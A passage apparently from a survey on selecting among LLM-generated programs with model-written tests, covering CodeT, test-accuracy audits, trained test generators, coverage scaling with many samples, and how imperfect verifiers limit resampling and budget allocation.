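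The best method can also change with the model that writes the candidates and tests. On HumanEval, CodeT beat ranking by passes alone when code-davinci-002 wrote both, but lost when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. CodeT still won on MBPP with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The candidates and tests changed together, so these experiments can't separate the effect of better candidates from that of better tests. Most of the models in these comparisons are small or more than a year old, and the GPT-5 results on Verilog show that gains measured with such models may not carry over to stronger ones.

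These accuracy figures all depend on the hidden tests, which can pass incorrect programs. Ma and colleagues give the example of a problem in which a player repeatedly removes two neighbouring numbers from a list and scores the difference between them. Two candidates passed all the benchmark's tests, but for the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one returned a best total of 159 and the other 167. A player can reach 159 by removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79, which are by then neighbours. The program that returned 167 ignores part of the rule about neighbours, so its total is impossible. The benchmark would count either program as correct, so a selector would score no higher for detecting the error and choosing the other program.

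## Audits of the tests that models write

A generated test can be wrong, or right but too easy to expose a faulty program. Researchers measure how often each happens by running the tests on programs they know to be correct or faulty. A reranking system doesn't know which programs are correct when it chooses among them.

### Accuracy and toxicity

Chen and colleagues checked CodeT's tests against HumanEval's reference solutions. They call a test correct if the reference solution passes it and "toxic" if the reference solution fails it but at least one candidate program passes. A task's test accuracy is the share of its tests that are correct.

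Suppose the task is to square a number. The test f(3) = 7 is wrong but harmless if no candidate returns 7, because every candidate fails it. The test f(3) = 6 is toxic if the pool contains a program that doubles its input, since only that program gains a point. Toxicity therefore depends on the candidates as well as the test. A larger pool is more likely to contain a program that passes a given wrong test, so adding candidates can make the same tests more toxic.

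The Codex models wrote more accurate and less toxic tests than CodeGen and InCoder, and models with better tests generally gained more from CodeT. In Chen and colleagues' earlier experiment, CodeT chose better from weaker models' candidates when code-davinci-002 wrote the tests. This result is stronger evidence that the tests caused the difference in gains.

Code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run, is a common measure of test quality. (It is unrelated to the coverage of a pool of candidates.) But a test can run every line of a program and still have the wrong expected output. On HumanEval, InCoder's tests ran 94.0% of the statements in the reference solutions, almost as many as the 95.7% for code-davinci-002. Yet replacing InCoder's tests with those from code-davinci-002 raised InCoder's selected accuracy from 20.6% to 26.8%.

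Good tests help even in small numbers. With code-davinci-002, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 56.5% using at most 10 tests per task, to 63.9% with at most 50, and to 65.8% with at most 500.

Some failures come from the task description. On 53 HumanEval tasks, CodeT had a correct candidate but ranked another group first. One of these tasks asks for a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd or even. Three candidates correctly added the first and last numbers and passed 158 tests. Four others added up the whole list and passed 138. CodeT multiplied the square root of each group's size by the number of tests it passed, which gave the wrong group 276 and the correct group 274.

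### Why expected outputs are wrong

In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) examined 100 invalid tests that models had written for two sets of Python tasks. Of these, 28 expected something the description didn't ask for, 27 came from misreading the task or its edge cases, and 19 used a wrong function or library call. Another 12 came from unclear descriptions, seven broke the rules for inputs, and seven had the wrong output format.

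Since predicting the output is so error-prone, a system might instead have the model write a program, run it on the test input and record the result. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, found that this can make the tests more accurate but the selection worse. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, predicted 34.0% of outputs correctly on LiveCodeBench problems when it took a majority vote over ten direct attempts. Running generated programs raised this to 46.3%. But when they used such tests to choose among 20 candidates for easy LiveCodeBench problems, the chosen program was correct 48.6% of the time, compared with 54.2% for CodeT with directly predicted outputs.

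Han and colleagues suggest that the outputs came from programs too similar to the candidates. If most programs for a task are wrong, their outputs are unreliable, and a test built on one favours any candidate that makes the same mistake. If most are correct, the tests are good, but a randomly chosen candidate would usually be correct anyway. The method may produce fewer wrong tests, but a larger share of them may be toxic, CodeT's term for wrong tests that incorrect candidates pass.

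Their own method, DUET, adds a second source of outputs. The model writes pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and works out the result by reasoning through it. Small coding errors then don't affect the output, but the model can make mistakes in long calculations. DUET votes over the outputs from both sources, giving extra weight to a source whose outputs all agree. This raised selected accuracy to 57.4%, compared with 55.9% for pseudocode alone.

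Reasoning about every input takes a lot of computation. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) first produce each expected output with a method that needs less, and switch to a more demanding one only when confidence in the result is low (*Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking*). Their system ranked programs better than earlier methods, and used less computation than running the more demanding method on every input.

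### Cross-checking tests against programs

Taherkhani and colleagues' method, ConVerTest, tries to remove wrong tests without a reference solution:

1. The model writes outlines of tests, each with an input but no expected output.
2. It completes each outline several times, and the system keeps the most common version.
3. Separately, the model writes candidate programs, asks itself questions about possible errors in each, and revises them.
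4. The system runs every candidate on every test, chooses a program by CodeT's square-root score, and discards all tests that this program fails.

The table gives the percentage of tests that the reference solution passes. BigCodeBench-Hard consists of tasks that use many software libraries, and LBPP has 161 handwritten Python problems.

| Model and benchmark | Written in one step | Outline first | Most common version | After cross-checking |
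|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, BigCodeBench-Hard | 61 | 68 | 72 | 86 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, BigCodeBench-Hard | 62 | 70 | 76 | 91 |
| Gemma 12B, BigCodeBench-Hard | 35 | 45 | 51 | 90 |
| GPT-5 mini, LBPP | 70 | 74 | 77 | 84 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, LBPP | 54 | 60 | 73 | 88 |
| Gemma 12B, LBPP | 38 | 45 | 53 | 84 |

Cross-checking kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests. Even when Qwen3-Coder wrote its tests in one step and its programs without revision, cross-checking raised the share of valid tests from 62% to 86% on BigCodeBench-Hard and from 54% to 89% on LBPP. But the remaining tests were less thorough, running 78% of the code on LBPP, compared with 93% for the full method.

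These results measure test quality and don't show that ConVerTest selects better programs. The filter keeps only the tests that CodeT's chosen program passes, so counting passes again on the same candidates can't rank another program above it. If that program is based on a misreading of the task, the filter also discards the tests that would have exposed the error. The remaining tests could still help check new programs.

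### An audit on industrial controllers

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, audited tests that newer models generated for a very different kind of program, one that runs on a programmable logic controller, a computer that controls industrial machinery. In each cycle, called a scan, the controller reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. Since the program can store data from earlier scans, a test case consists of a sequence of inputs and the outputs expected after each one.

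Eight models, including GPT-5.5, wrote programs for 301 tasks. In the researchers' method, CycleGen, a model first writes up to six test cases without seeing any code. It then writes five candidate programs and gets one chance to repair each one that fails to compile. CycleGen returns the candidate that does best on the tests.

Chen, Hu and colleagues audited the tests that the eight models wrote for 24 of the tasks, 192 sets in total. Of these, 138 had a valid format and gave repeatable results on the reference program. The expected outputs in those 138 sets matched the reference program's in 83.88% of scans, but the reference program passed every test case in only 75 of the sets.

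A set covered about 19 scans on average, and 54% of the sets had no errors. If errors were independent and equally likely in every scan, only a few percent of the sets would have none. The errors were instead concentrated in the other 63 sets. A model that misunderstands a task would produce this pattern, as would a single mistake that carries over from one scan to the next. Both break the assumption of independent tests that the mathematical guarantees rely on.

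Chen, Hu and colleagues also checked whether the tests could catch faults. They made 50 small changes, such as altering a comparison, to the reference programs for 18 of the tasks. Sets of tests that accepted the original program rejected the altered one in 99 of 135 cases (73%). Only 43 of the 192 sets accepted the original and caught at least one altered version, though some sets had no altered version to catch.

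Even these flawed tests improved selection slightly. Across all tasks and models, accuracy was 81.69% for the first repaired candidate that compiled and 83.31% for the candidate chosen using the tests. Using the tests changed 49 outcomes from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong. It also raised average token use by about half, from 11,922 to 18,197 per task.

Increasing the number of candidates from five to eight used 38.8% more tokens and raised the share of pools containing a program with the right behaviour from 86.42% to 87.58%. However, CycleGen solved four fewer of the 2,408 combinations of task and model than it did with five candidates.

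With five candidates, CycleGen passed over a usable correct program 69 times. In 28 of these cases, a wrong program scored better on the tests, and in 15 it tied with the correct one. In the other 26, the tests either didn't run properly or weren't usable. In 13 of the 15 ties, the correct and wrong programs gave identical outputs for every test input, so correcting the expected outputs would not have separated them. Only a new input on which their outputs differed could have done so.

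### Choosing inputs that separate programs

Ma and colleagues found that a few discriminating inputs can be more useful than many random ones on contest problems. The choice of inputs matters most on hard problems. The table gives selected accuracy on OJBench, a set of difficult contest problems, for 64 candidates from Qwen3-235B. The Agentic Verifier is the model Ma and colleagues trained to search for discriminating inputs.

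| Selection | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random candidate | 92.1% | 48.6% | 9.9% |
| Random inputs | 99.4% | 71.9% | 24.7% |
| Agentic Verifier's inputs | 99.9% | 80.3% | 44.0% |

On easy problems, most candidates were already correct, so almost any inputs would be enough to pick a correct one. On hard problems, the trained verifier's improvement over picking a candidate at random was more than twice that of random inputs. Human-written tests can also lack inputs that separate correct programs from wrong ones, as in the earlier example of a wrong program that passed all of a benchmark's tests.

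### When one accepted program supplies the outputs

Researchers who build benchmarks or training data often have an accepted program for each problem. They can run it to get the expected outputs, so the model only has to write inputs. This avoids mistakes the model would make in predicting outputs, but an invalid input can still produce a misleading test. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a problem in which a program must work out whole-number lengths from a list of numbers. The automatic validator didn't check whether such lengths existed, so it accepted an impossible input, and the resulting test rejected correct programs.

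*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) checked the expected outputs in tests that two small open models wrote for contest problems. The check covered 114 problems from outside the development data and used inputs for which three accepted programs gave the same output. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's expected outputs matched that output only 27.79% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B's only 50.12%.

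The researchers then replaced the models' outputs with those of one accepted program. They altered the generated inputs to create more tests, and kept up to three tests per problem that together rejected the most wrong submissions. They measured the results on wrong submissions that they had not used to choose the tests. Altering the inputs appeared to raise the share of these that the tests caught by 11.58 points for the first model and 12.57 for the second. But after the researchers removed every test on which the other accepted programs failed or disagreed, the gains fell to 2.12 and 2.18 points.

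Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from tests on which the accepted programs disagreed. Two doctoral students examined 300 of the disputed inputs, drawn from this set and the development problems, without knowing how any program had behaved on them. After weighting the sample to represent all disputed inputs, Liang and colleagues estimate that both students would judge 94.41% invalid and 3.60% valid. Disagreement between accepted programs is thus good evidence that an input is invalid, but not proof.

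Asking the model for more tests caught more wrong submissions than altering the tests it had already written. With the same number of inputs, two further model calls caught 10.91 percentage points more of the wrong submissions than alteration did for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and 6.01 points more for Qwen3.5-9B, after disputed tests were removed.

Checking against a second accepted program is a simple safeguard, and it reduced the apparent gains from alteration to between 3.60 and 4.32 points across both sets of problems. When Ma and colleagues built tests for their training data, they similarly kept an input only if a large majority of reference programs agreed on the output. *CodeContests-O* (2026) takes outputs from a single reference solution but also runs other correct programs on the tests. If a correct program fails a test, the model receives that failure as feedback for the next round.

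Liang and colleagues also tested whether such feedback helps. Over three rounds, they told the models which wrong programs each earlier test had caught. For comparison, they created a placebo by shuffling these results among the tests, so that the models saw similar numbers of successes but couldn't tell which test had caught which program. They compared both with independent calls that gave no feedback:

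| Change in wrong submissions caught | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Real feedback | −6.11 points | +2.73 points |
| Shuffled feedback | −6.24 points | +3.23 points |

The multi-round format hurt one model and helped the other, but the accuracy of the feedback made almost no difference. On 138 further problems, real feedback beat the placebo by 1.99 and 0.28 points, which was inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance. Larger models may make better use of the details in the feedback. The experiment shows that improvement over several rounds doesn't prove that a model has learned from its test results.

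### Training models to write better tests

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, train one model to write both programs and tests. When it writes a test, it sees the problem and one of its own recent programs. The reward for tests changes during training:

- In the first stage, the model earns 1 if the reference solution passes the test, and 0 otherwise.
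- In the second stage, it earns 1 only if the reference solution passes and a particular wrong program fails.

Neither stage rewards tests copied from the problem description. The first stage is necessary because without it a weak model, which almost never meets the second condition at the start, would have little to learn from.

One training problem gives some of the scores recorded during a football match and asks for the greatest number of times the score could have been tied, including the opening 0:0. The model wrote a test with the scores 0:0, 2:2 and 3:3. The correct answer is 4, since the match could also have passed through 1:1. The wrong program returned 5 because it counted 2:2 twice, once as the end of one interval and once as the start of the next.

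Xu and colleagues explain the two training stages with a guarantee of the same form as the one Sun and colleagues proved for counting passes, with d − e in place of the tests' average discriminative power. Here e is the share of tests that the reference solution fails. Each wrong candidate has a share of tests that it fails but the reference solution passes, and d is the smallest of these shares. The guarantee applies only if d is greater than e. The first stage aims to lower e, and the second to raise d. With 32 candidates and 32 tests, a difference of 0.6 between d and e guarantees a correct choice about 90% of the time.

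To see which part of the training mattered, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on programs alone, tests alone, or both. They drew 16 candidates per problem on TACO, a large collection of contest problems, and 32 on LiveCodeBench, without using public tests. The table compares a random candidate with the one chosen using the model's own tests.

| Training | TACO: random | TACO: chosen | LiveCodeBench: random | LiveCodeBench: chosen |
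|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.63% | 5.78% | 14.38% | 22.00% |
| Programs only | 11.16% | 11.92% | 18.53% | 21.05% |
| Tests only | 7.85% | 15.35% | 15.95% | 23.26% |
| Both | 12.31% | 20.52% | 20.63% | 27.47% |

Training on programs alone made the candidates better but barely improved how well the model chose among them on TACO. Training on tests alone improved selection much more, and combining the two worked best.

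Before training, a random candidate from a 7-billion-parameter version was correct 28.56% of the time on LiveCodeBench. Choosing candidates with the model's own tests raised this to 43.01%, choosing with the two or three public tests per problem raised it to 45.99%, and using both raised it to 46.15%. After training, accuracy was 48.79% with the model's own tests and 54.75% with both.

The second stage of training was important for these gains. On TACO, Xu and colleagues first discarded candidates that failed a public test, then ranked the rest with generated tests. For a 7B model trained only in the first stage, this ranking raised accuracy from 35.83% to 36.70%. After both stages, it raised accuracy from 36.26% to 39.40%. When no public tests were used, writing four tests per candidate instead of one added only one to two points for the fully trained models.

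Each test requires its own model call, which uses 22% to 34% as many tokens as writing a candidate. Training also requires a reference solution for every problem, although the trained model doesn't need one when it ranks new programs.

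## Measurements of accuracy as the number of model calls grows

Each extra candidate or generated test uses more tokens, so a user has to decide when to stop. Coverage often keeps rising over thousands of samples, but selected accuracy usually levels off much sooner, and with some ranking methods it falls.

### Coverage over thousands of samples

In 2024, Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 programs for each of 140 CodeContests problems. The coverage of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1%, or about ten problems, with 10,000. GPT-4o solved more problems than the Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters when each model had one attempt, but with enough samples both Llama models solved more than GPT-4o did in one. Eight Pythia models solved nothing in 10,000 attempts per problem, perhaps because they had seen less code in training.

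Brown and colleagues describe the curves with the formula

c ≈ exp(a · k^b)

where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and benchmark. At k = 1 the formula gives exp(a), so a is roughly the logarithm of single-sample coverage and therefore negative. The exponent b is negative too, so k^b shrinks towards zero as k grows, and coverage approaches 100%.

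For example, a curve through Gemma-2B's two figures has a ≈ −8.5 and b ≈ −0.127. It gives coverage of 0.17% for 10 samples, 0.87% for 100 and 2.9% for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in samples adds more percentage points than the one before but multiplies coverage by a smaller factor, which falls from almost 9 to about 2.5.

The formula is approximate, and some curves clearly depart from it, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct's curve on formal proofs. Models from the same family tend to have curves of the same shape when the number of samples is plotted on a logarithmic scale. If a small model needs ten times as many samples to go from 20% to 40% coverage, a larger model from the same family also needs about ten times as many, but starts from a smaller number.

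Coverage rises slowly because tasks differ in difficulty, as in the earlier mathematics example. If a model's probability of success per attempt, p, were 0.5 on every task, nine attempts would leave only 0.2% of tasks unsolved. But if p varies evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the average chance that k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1), so nine attempts leave 10% unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. Iyengar proves a general version. If the density of p near zero behaves like C · p^(α−1), the unsolved share for large k is about

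C · Γ(α) · k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function. The more tasks a model almost never solves, the smaller α is, and the more slowly coverage rises. This agrees with Brown and colleagues' formula when coverage is high, since −log c is then almost equal to the unsolved share.

Real benchmarks contain tasks that no attempt solves, although both formulas imply that enough attempts would solve every task. Iyengar treated the 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified as 175 attempts at each issue, and 26 of the 500 issues remained unresolved. Power laws fitted to small random groups of these systems overestimated the coverage of the rest in every setting, by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points on average.

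Greater variety among the attempts doesn't always help. *More Programs or More Rolls?* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared programs for organising a model's calls on mathematics problems. Running nine programs three times each gave a coverage of 98.70%, the same as running one program 27 times.

### What coverage costs, and why it assumes perfect tests

On SWE-bench Lite, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model from 2024, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. At $0.0072 per attempt, 250 attempts cost about $1.80 per issue. Brown and colleagues also compared five DeepSeek attempts with one attempt by more expensive models, with each model using the same software to read and edit the code.

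| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Cost for 300 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

The comparison favours DeepSeek because it counts an issue as solved if any of the five attempts passes the hidden tests. A user without those tests would have to pick one of the five. To match Claude's single attempt, the user would need to pick a correct fix for 90% of the issues where DeepSeek had produced one, or 81% to match GPT-4o. All of Brown and colleagues' coding curves also rely on the assumption that the grading tests are available to identify a correct program.

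The grading tests were also imperfect. On 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues, the same fix could pass on one run and fail on the next. Brown and colleagues ran these tests 11 times and took the majority result. Leaving out the affected issues did not change the trend. Of the 122 CodeContests problems that came with Python solutions listed as correct, 35 had at least one such solution that failed the tests. Some problems allow several right answers but have tests that accept only one, so extra samples can raise coverage just because one happens to match the expected answer.

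The number of samples is a poor measure of computation when models differ in size. For the same computation, many samples from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered more mathematics problems than fewer samples from the 70-billion-parameter one, but on CodeContests the larger model was almost always the better choice. Samples for the same task also share a prompt, which the hardware needs to process only once, so a hundred samples can take much less computation than a hundred unrelated requests.

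### How many tests CodeT needs

CodeT makes 200 model calls per task on HumanEval and MBPP. On APPS it makes 50 for programs and 50 for tests, and on CodeContests it makes 1,000 for programs and 50 for tests. To find out how many test calls CodeT needs, Chen and colleagues used the same 100 candidates per HumanEval task from code-davinci-002 and varied both the number of test calls and the number of tests they kept from each call. The table gives selected accuracy.

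| Test calls | 1 test kept per call | 2 tests | 3 tests | 4 tests | 5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.5% | 62.2% | 62.9% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| 20 | 57.5% | 62.8% | 63.2% | 64.5% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 60.7% | 63.2% | 65.5% | 65.7% | 65.2% |
| 100 | 62.4% | 63.6% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.8% |

Ten tests gave about half of the total improvement over the greedy program's 47.0% accuracy. With up to five tests kept per call, increasing the number of calls from 10 to 100 added only 1.9 points, or about three tasks.

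For a given number of tests, accuracy was higher when each call produced several. With 100 tests, it was 62.4% when each test came from a separate call and 64.2% when they came from 20 calls, possibly because a model often begins with the same obvious test, and later tests in the same answer are more likely to use different inputs because the earlier ones are in the model's context. Longer answers use more tokens, so the cost falls by less than the number of calls.

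The weaker code-cushman-001 gained less from its first tests. Its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 37.8% with ten tests. With five tests per call, it reached 45.4% at 50 calls and 44.5% at 100. These experiments always used 100 candidates, so they don't show how many candidates CodeT needs.

### From eight candidates to 64

In their contest experiments, Ma and colleagues compared seven ranking methods on five benchmarks with two Qwen3 models. They reported accuracy with pools of 8 and 64 candidates. The table shows the change in accuracy from 8 to 64 candidates, averaged over the ten combinations of model and benchmark. The last column counts the combinations in which accuracy fell.

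| Method | From a random candidate to the best of 8 | From 8 to 64 | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.4 points | −1.7 points | 8 of 10 |
| MBR-exec, hard | +1.1 | +2.1 | 1 of 10 |
| MBR-exec, soft | +3.9 | +0.9 | 0 of 10 |
| CodeT | +4.5 | +0.5 | 3 of 10 |
| CodeRM | +4.5 | −0.2 | 6 of 10 |
| Random inputs | +5.7 | +0.2 | 3 of 10 |
| Agentic Verifier | +7.8 | +1.6 | 0 of 10 |

Most methods got nearly all their benefit from the first eight candidates. With random inputs, choosing among eight candidates instead of taking one at random added 5.7 points, while the next 56 added 0.2. Even the Agentic Verifier gained about five times as much from the first eight as from the other 56. Adding candidates slightly lowered accuracy in the industrial-controller experiments, where the pool grew only from five to eight.

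The reward model got worse on all five benchmarks with the larger Qwen3 model, and fell most on the CodeForces set, from 39.7% to 34.4%. Choosing the top score from a larger pool can lower accuracy if many of the top-scoring programs are wrong. CodeT's biggest fall was from 72.7% to 70.5% on LiveCodeBench, and CodeRM's was from 21.3% to 18.5% on ICPC-Eval, both with the smaller model.

Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The results for eight candidates average 100 random draws, while those for 64 come from a single pool. On ICPC-Eval, which has 118 problems, solving one more or one fewer changes accuracy by 0.8 points. Chance is less likely to explain the reward model's repeated losses.

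The hard version of MBR-exec gained the most from the extra candidates, probably because it started low. This version requires programs to match on every input, and few programs in a pool of eight may do so. With 64 candidates, the groups of matching programs are larger and a vote between them is more informative.

Voting gains little from rare correct answers, however many samples a system draws. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples will not win a vote, though it counts towards coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. In Brown and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from any of their three selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

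### A weak model with unlimited attempts

With perfect tests, a weak model can overtake a stronger one if it tries often enough. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined what happens when the tests miss errors. Their system sampled programs until one passed the original HumanEval or MBPP tests, then returned that program. They checked whether it was correct using the more thorough tests of HumanEval+ or MBPP+. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, from models ranging from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o.

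With unlimited attempts, the system's accuracy on a task reaches the precision ceiling, here the probability that a program that passes the original tests is correct. Averaged over all tasks, this ceiling was lower for weaker models. For some it was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so they could never catch up by sampling more. The comparison comes down to two numbers: a weak model cannot match a strong one if

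P(correct | pass) for the weak model < P(correct) for the strong model

One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. The older open model CodeGen wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. The program passed all the original tests, which contained only integers. Sampling again would not help, because the system stops at the first program that passes.

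The difference between weak and strong models came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. Better tests would therefore raise the limit. Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people and did not determine what happens with generated ones.

### Why stronger models' mistakes pass more tests

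Iyengar reports that, across 17 models on HumanEval, wrong programs from more accurate models passed the original tests more often. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs usually fail only on unusual inputs, while many of a weak model's fail on the first test.

The two results describe different probabilities. Iyengar measured P(pass | wrong), the chance that a wrong program passes. Stroebl and colleagues were concerned with P(wrong | pass), the chance that a program is wrong when it has passed. Bayes' rule connects them. With p, the share of programs that are correct, and the verifier's acceptance rates τ for correct programs and f for wrong ones,

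P(wrong | pass) = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + τp)

Suppose that 5% of a weak model's programs are correct and 85% of a strong model's are. These two figures are invented, but the pass rates for wrong programs are the measured 1.5% and 31%. Assume also that every correct program passes. Out of 1,000 programs from each model, we would expect:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all of which pass | 50 | 850 |
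| Wrong programs | 950 | 150 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 14 | 47 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 22% | 5% |

A wrong program from the strong model is about twenty times as likely to pass as one from the weak model, but the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, so its passing programs are much less likely to be wrong. The weak model's passing programs are correct 78% of the time, which is below the strong model's 85% on a first attempt. This calculation treats all tasks as equally hard, but the real limit is an average over tasks.

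Users who switch to a stronger model should therefore measure the verifier's error rates again. Adjusting the threshold can help if the verifier gives a score, but pass/fail tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on two Llama models' answers to mathematics problems. With the same threshold for both Llama models, 16 reward models accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. With a separate threshold for each Llama model, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about as many as chance would produce.

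### When a wrong program is worse than none

Accuracy treats a wrong program and no program as equally bad, but a program with a hidden bug may do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a reward of 1 for a correct program, a penalty for a false positive, and 0 if nothing passed within K attempts. They tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best K was at most 5 for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even though the calculation ignored the cost of model calls.

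The reason is that the tasks still unsolved after a few attempts are mostly hard ones, on which a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval+:

- 58% of tasks are easy, and each attempt at one is correct with probability 0.87.
- 42% are hard, and each attempt at one is correct with probability 0.13.
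- The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

On the first attempt, the probability of returning a correct program is 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.13, or about 0.56. The probability of returning a wrong one is (0.58 × 0.13 + 0.42 × 0.87) × 0.25, or about 0.11. If the tests reject the program, the task is probably hard. An easy task leads to a rejection 10% of the time and a hard one 65% of the time, so the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. Repeating the calculation gives:

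| Attempt | Reached and returns a correct program | Reached and returns a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.559 | 0.110 |
| Second | 0.085 | 0.061 |
| Third | 0.028 | 0.039 |

If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the system should stop after two attempts, because the third is more likely to return a wrong program than a correct one. If the penalty is twice the reward, it should stop after one attempt, and if the penalty is more than about five times the reward, it shouldn't try at all. With no penalty, every extra attempt still helps, and the probability of a correct result eventually reaches 0.72. The best number of attempts therefore depends on what the program is for, and a security-critical system may need a much lower limit than a throwaway script.

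The best limit also varied between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, false positives became much more common as the number of attempts grew. The increase was more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, so it was worth making many more attempts with them when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Wrong programs that passed the tests (false positives) also tended to be harder to read. In a separate experiment, the prompts asked for particular naming styles, short lines or comments. The false positives followed these instructions less often than the correct programs did.

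### Choosing a model and a number of samples

A fixed budget might cover one program from a large model or several from a small one. SPLIT, Iyengar's method for dividing a budget, chooses between these options using a pilot, a small set of tasks with known answers. From the pilot, SPLIT estimates how often each model succeeds, how often the verifier makes mistakes and how much the models' failures overlap. It then uses the success formula described earlier to predict which combination will do best.

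Iyengar tested SPLIT on 140 CodeContests problems, using samples that Brown and colleagues had published from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma-7B. Iyengar used the public tests to choose a program and the full set of tests to grade it. The experiment took 80,403 program runs on a laptop but no new model calls. SPLIT learned from 32 samples per model on half the problems, and Iyengar measured its success on the other half.

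The budgets ranged from 4 to 256 units per problem, where one unit is the compute used for one sample from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how far each rule fell short of the best choice in hindsight, averaged over budgets and ten random divisions of the problems. The first column bases the compute per sample on model size alone, and the second also includes answer length.

| Rule | Cost by size | Cost by size and length |
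|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.62 points | 0.46 points |
| SPLIT, assuming independent errors | 1.46 | 1.34 |
| Always use the strongest model | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Divide the budget equally among the models | 2.33 | 2.53 |
| Use the model with the highest accuracy per unit of cost | 3.74 | 3.35 |

These losses are substantial relative to SPLIT's own accuracy, which was only 2.9% at the smallest budget and 15.3% at the largest. The evidence doesn't show that SPLIT is better than always using the strongest model, since the 0.32-point difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.43). When all models cost the same per token, always using the strongest model was better by half a point. On mathematics problems with a simulated verifier, it trailed SPLIT by about 12 points. At small budgets it returned nothing, because the budget did not cover even one sample from the large model.

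Choosing the model with the highest accuracy per unit of cost did worst on CodeContests. Price per sample is misleading here because a cheap model may never solve the harder problems. Brown and colleagues similarly found that the larger Llama model gave better coverage on CodeContests for the same computation.

Mixing two models helps only if one can solve problems that the other can't. The estimated correlations between models' success rates on the mathematics and CodeContests problems ranged from 0.67 to 0.96, so the models mostly failed on the same problems. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on mathematics was predicted to gain 5 points if their failures were independent, but it gained 1.6 points.

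A pilot is less useful for predicting success with many more samples. When Iyengar extended a power law for coverage to predict selected accuracy with real verifiers, the predictions were off by 6 to 24 points because the formula does not account for false positives. Fitting the power law to selected accuracy instead reduced the average error on CodeContests to 2.77 points, while SPLIT's average error was 2.13 points. A power law was slightly more accurate than SPLIT at predicting coverage.

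### Stopping at the first accepted program

The number of model calls can vary by task. In the model behind SPLIT, a system does no worse by returning the first accepted program, so it can skip the remaining calls. Iyengar simulated this stopping rule on CodeContests, using each problem's measured success and error rates.

| Budget per problem | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the whole budget | 2.90% | 7.14% | 11.04% | 15.31% |
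| Stop at the first accepted program | 2.82% | 6.90% | 10.91% | 15.21% |
| Share of the budget used when stopping early | 95% | 93% | 85% | 75% |
| Stop early and spend the savings on other problems | 2.98% | 7.16% | 11.68% | 16.03% |
| Best fixed plan in hindsight | 3.22% | 7.32% | 11.85% | 16.47% |

At the largest budget, stopping early cut the cost by a quarter and lowered success by only 0.1 points. Spending the savings on unsolved problems raised success by 0.7 points. A more elaborate policy also reconsidered, after each rejection, which model to use and which problem to work on. It beat the fixed plan by 0.56 points on average, but its advantage over stopping early and sharing the savings was too small to rule out chance. The gains were limited because none of the models could solve most of the problems, so the savings often went to problems they could not solve.

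Early stopping requires a verifier that can judge each candidate separately. This rules out CodeT and output clustering, which depend on agreement among candidates. Early stopping can also increase waiting time, because a system that draws 64 samples at once may finish sooner than one that draws ten samples one at a time.

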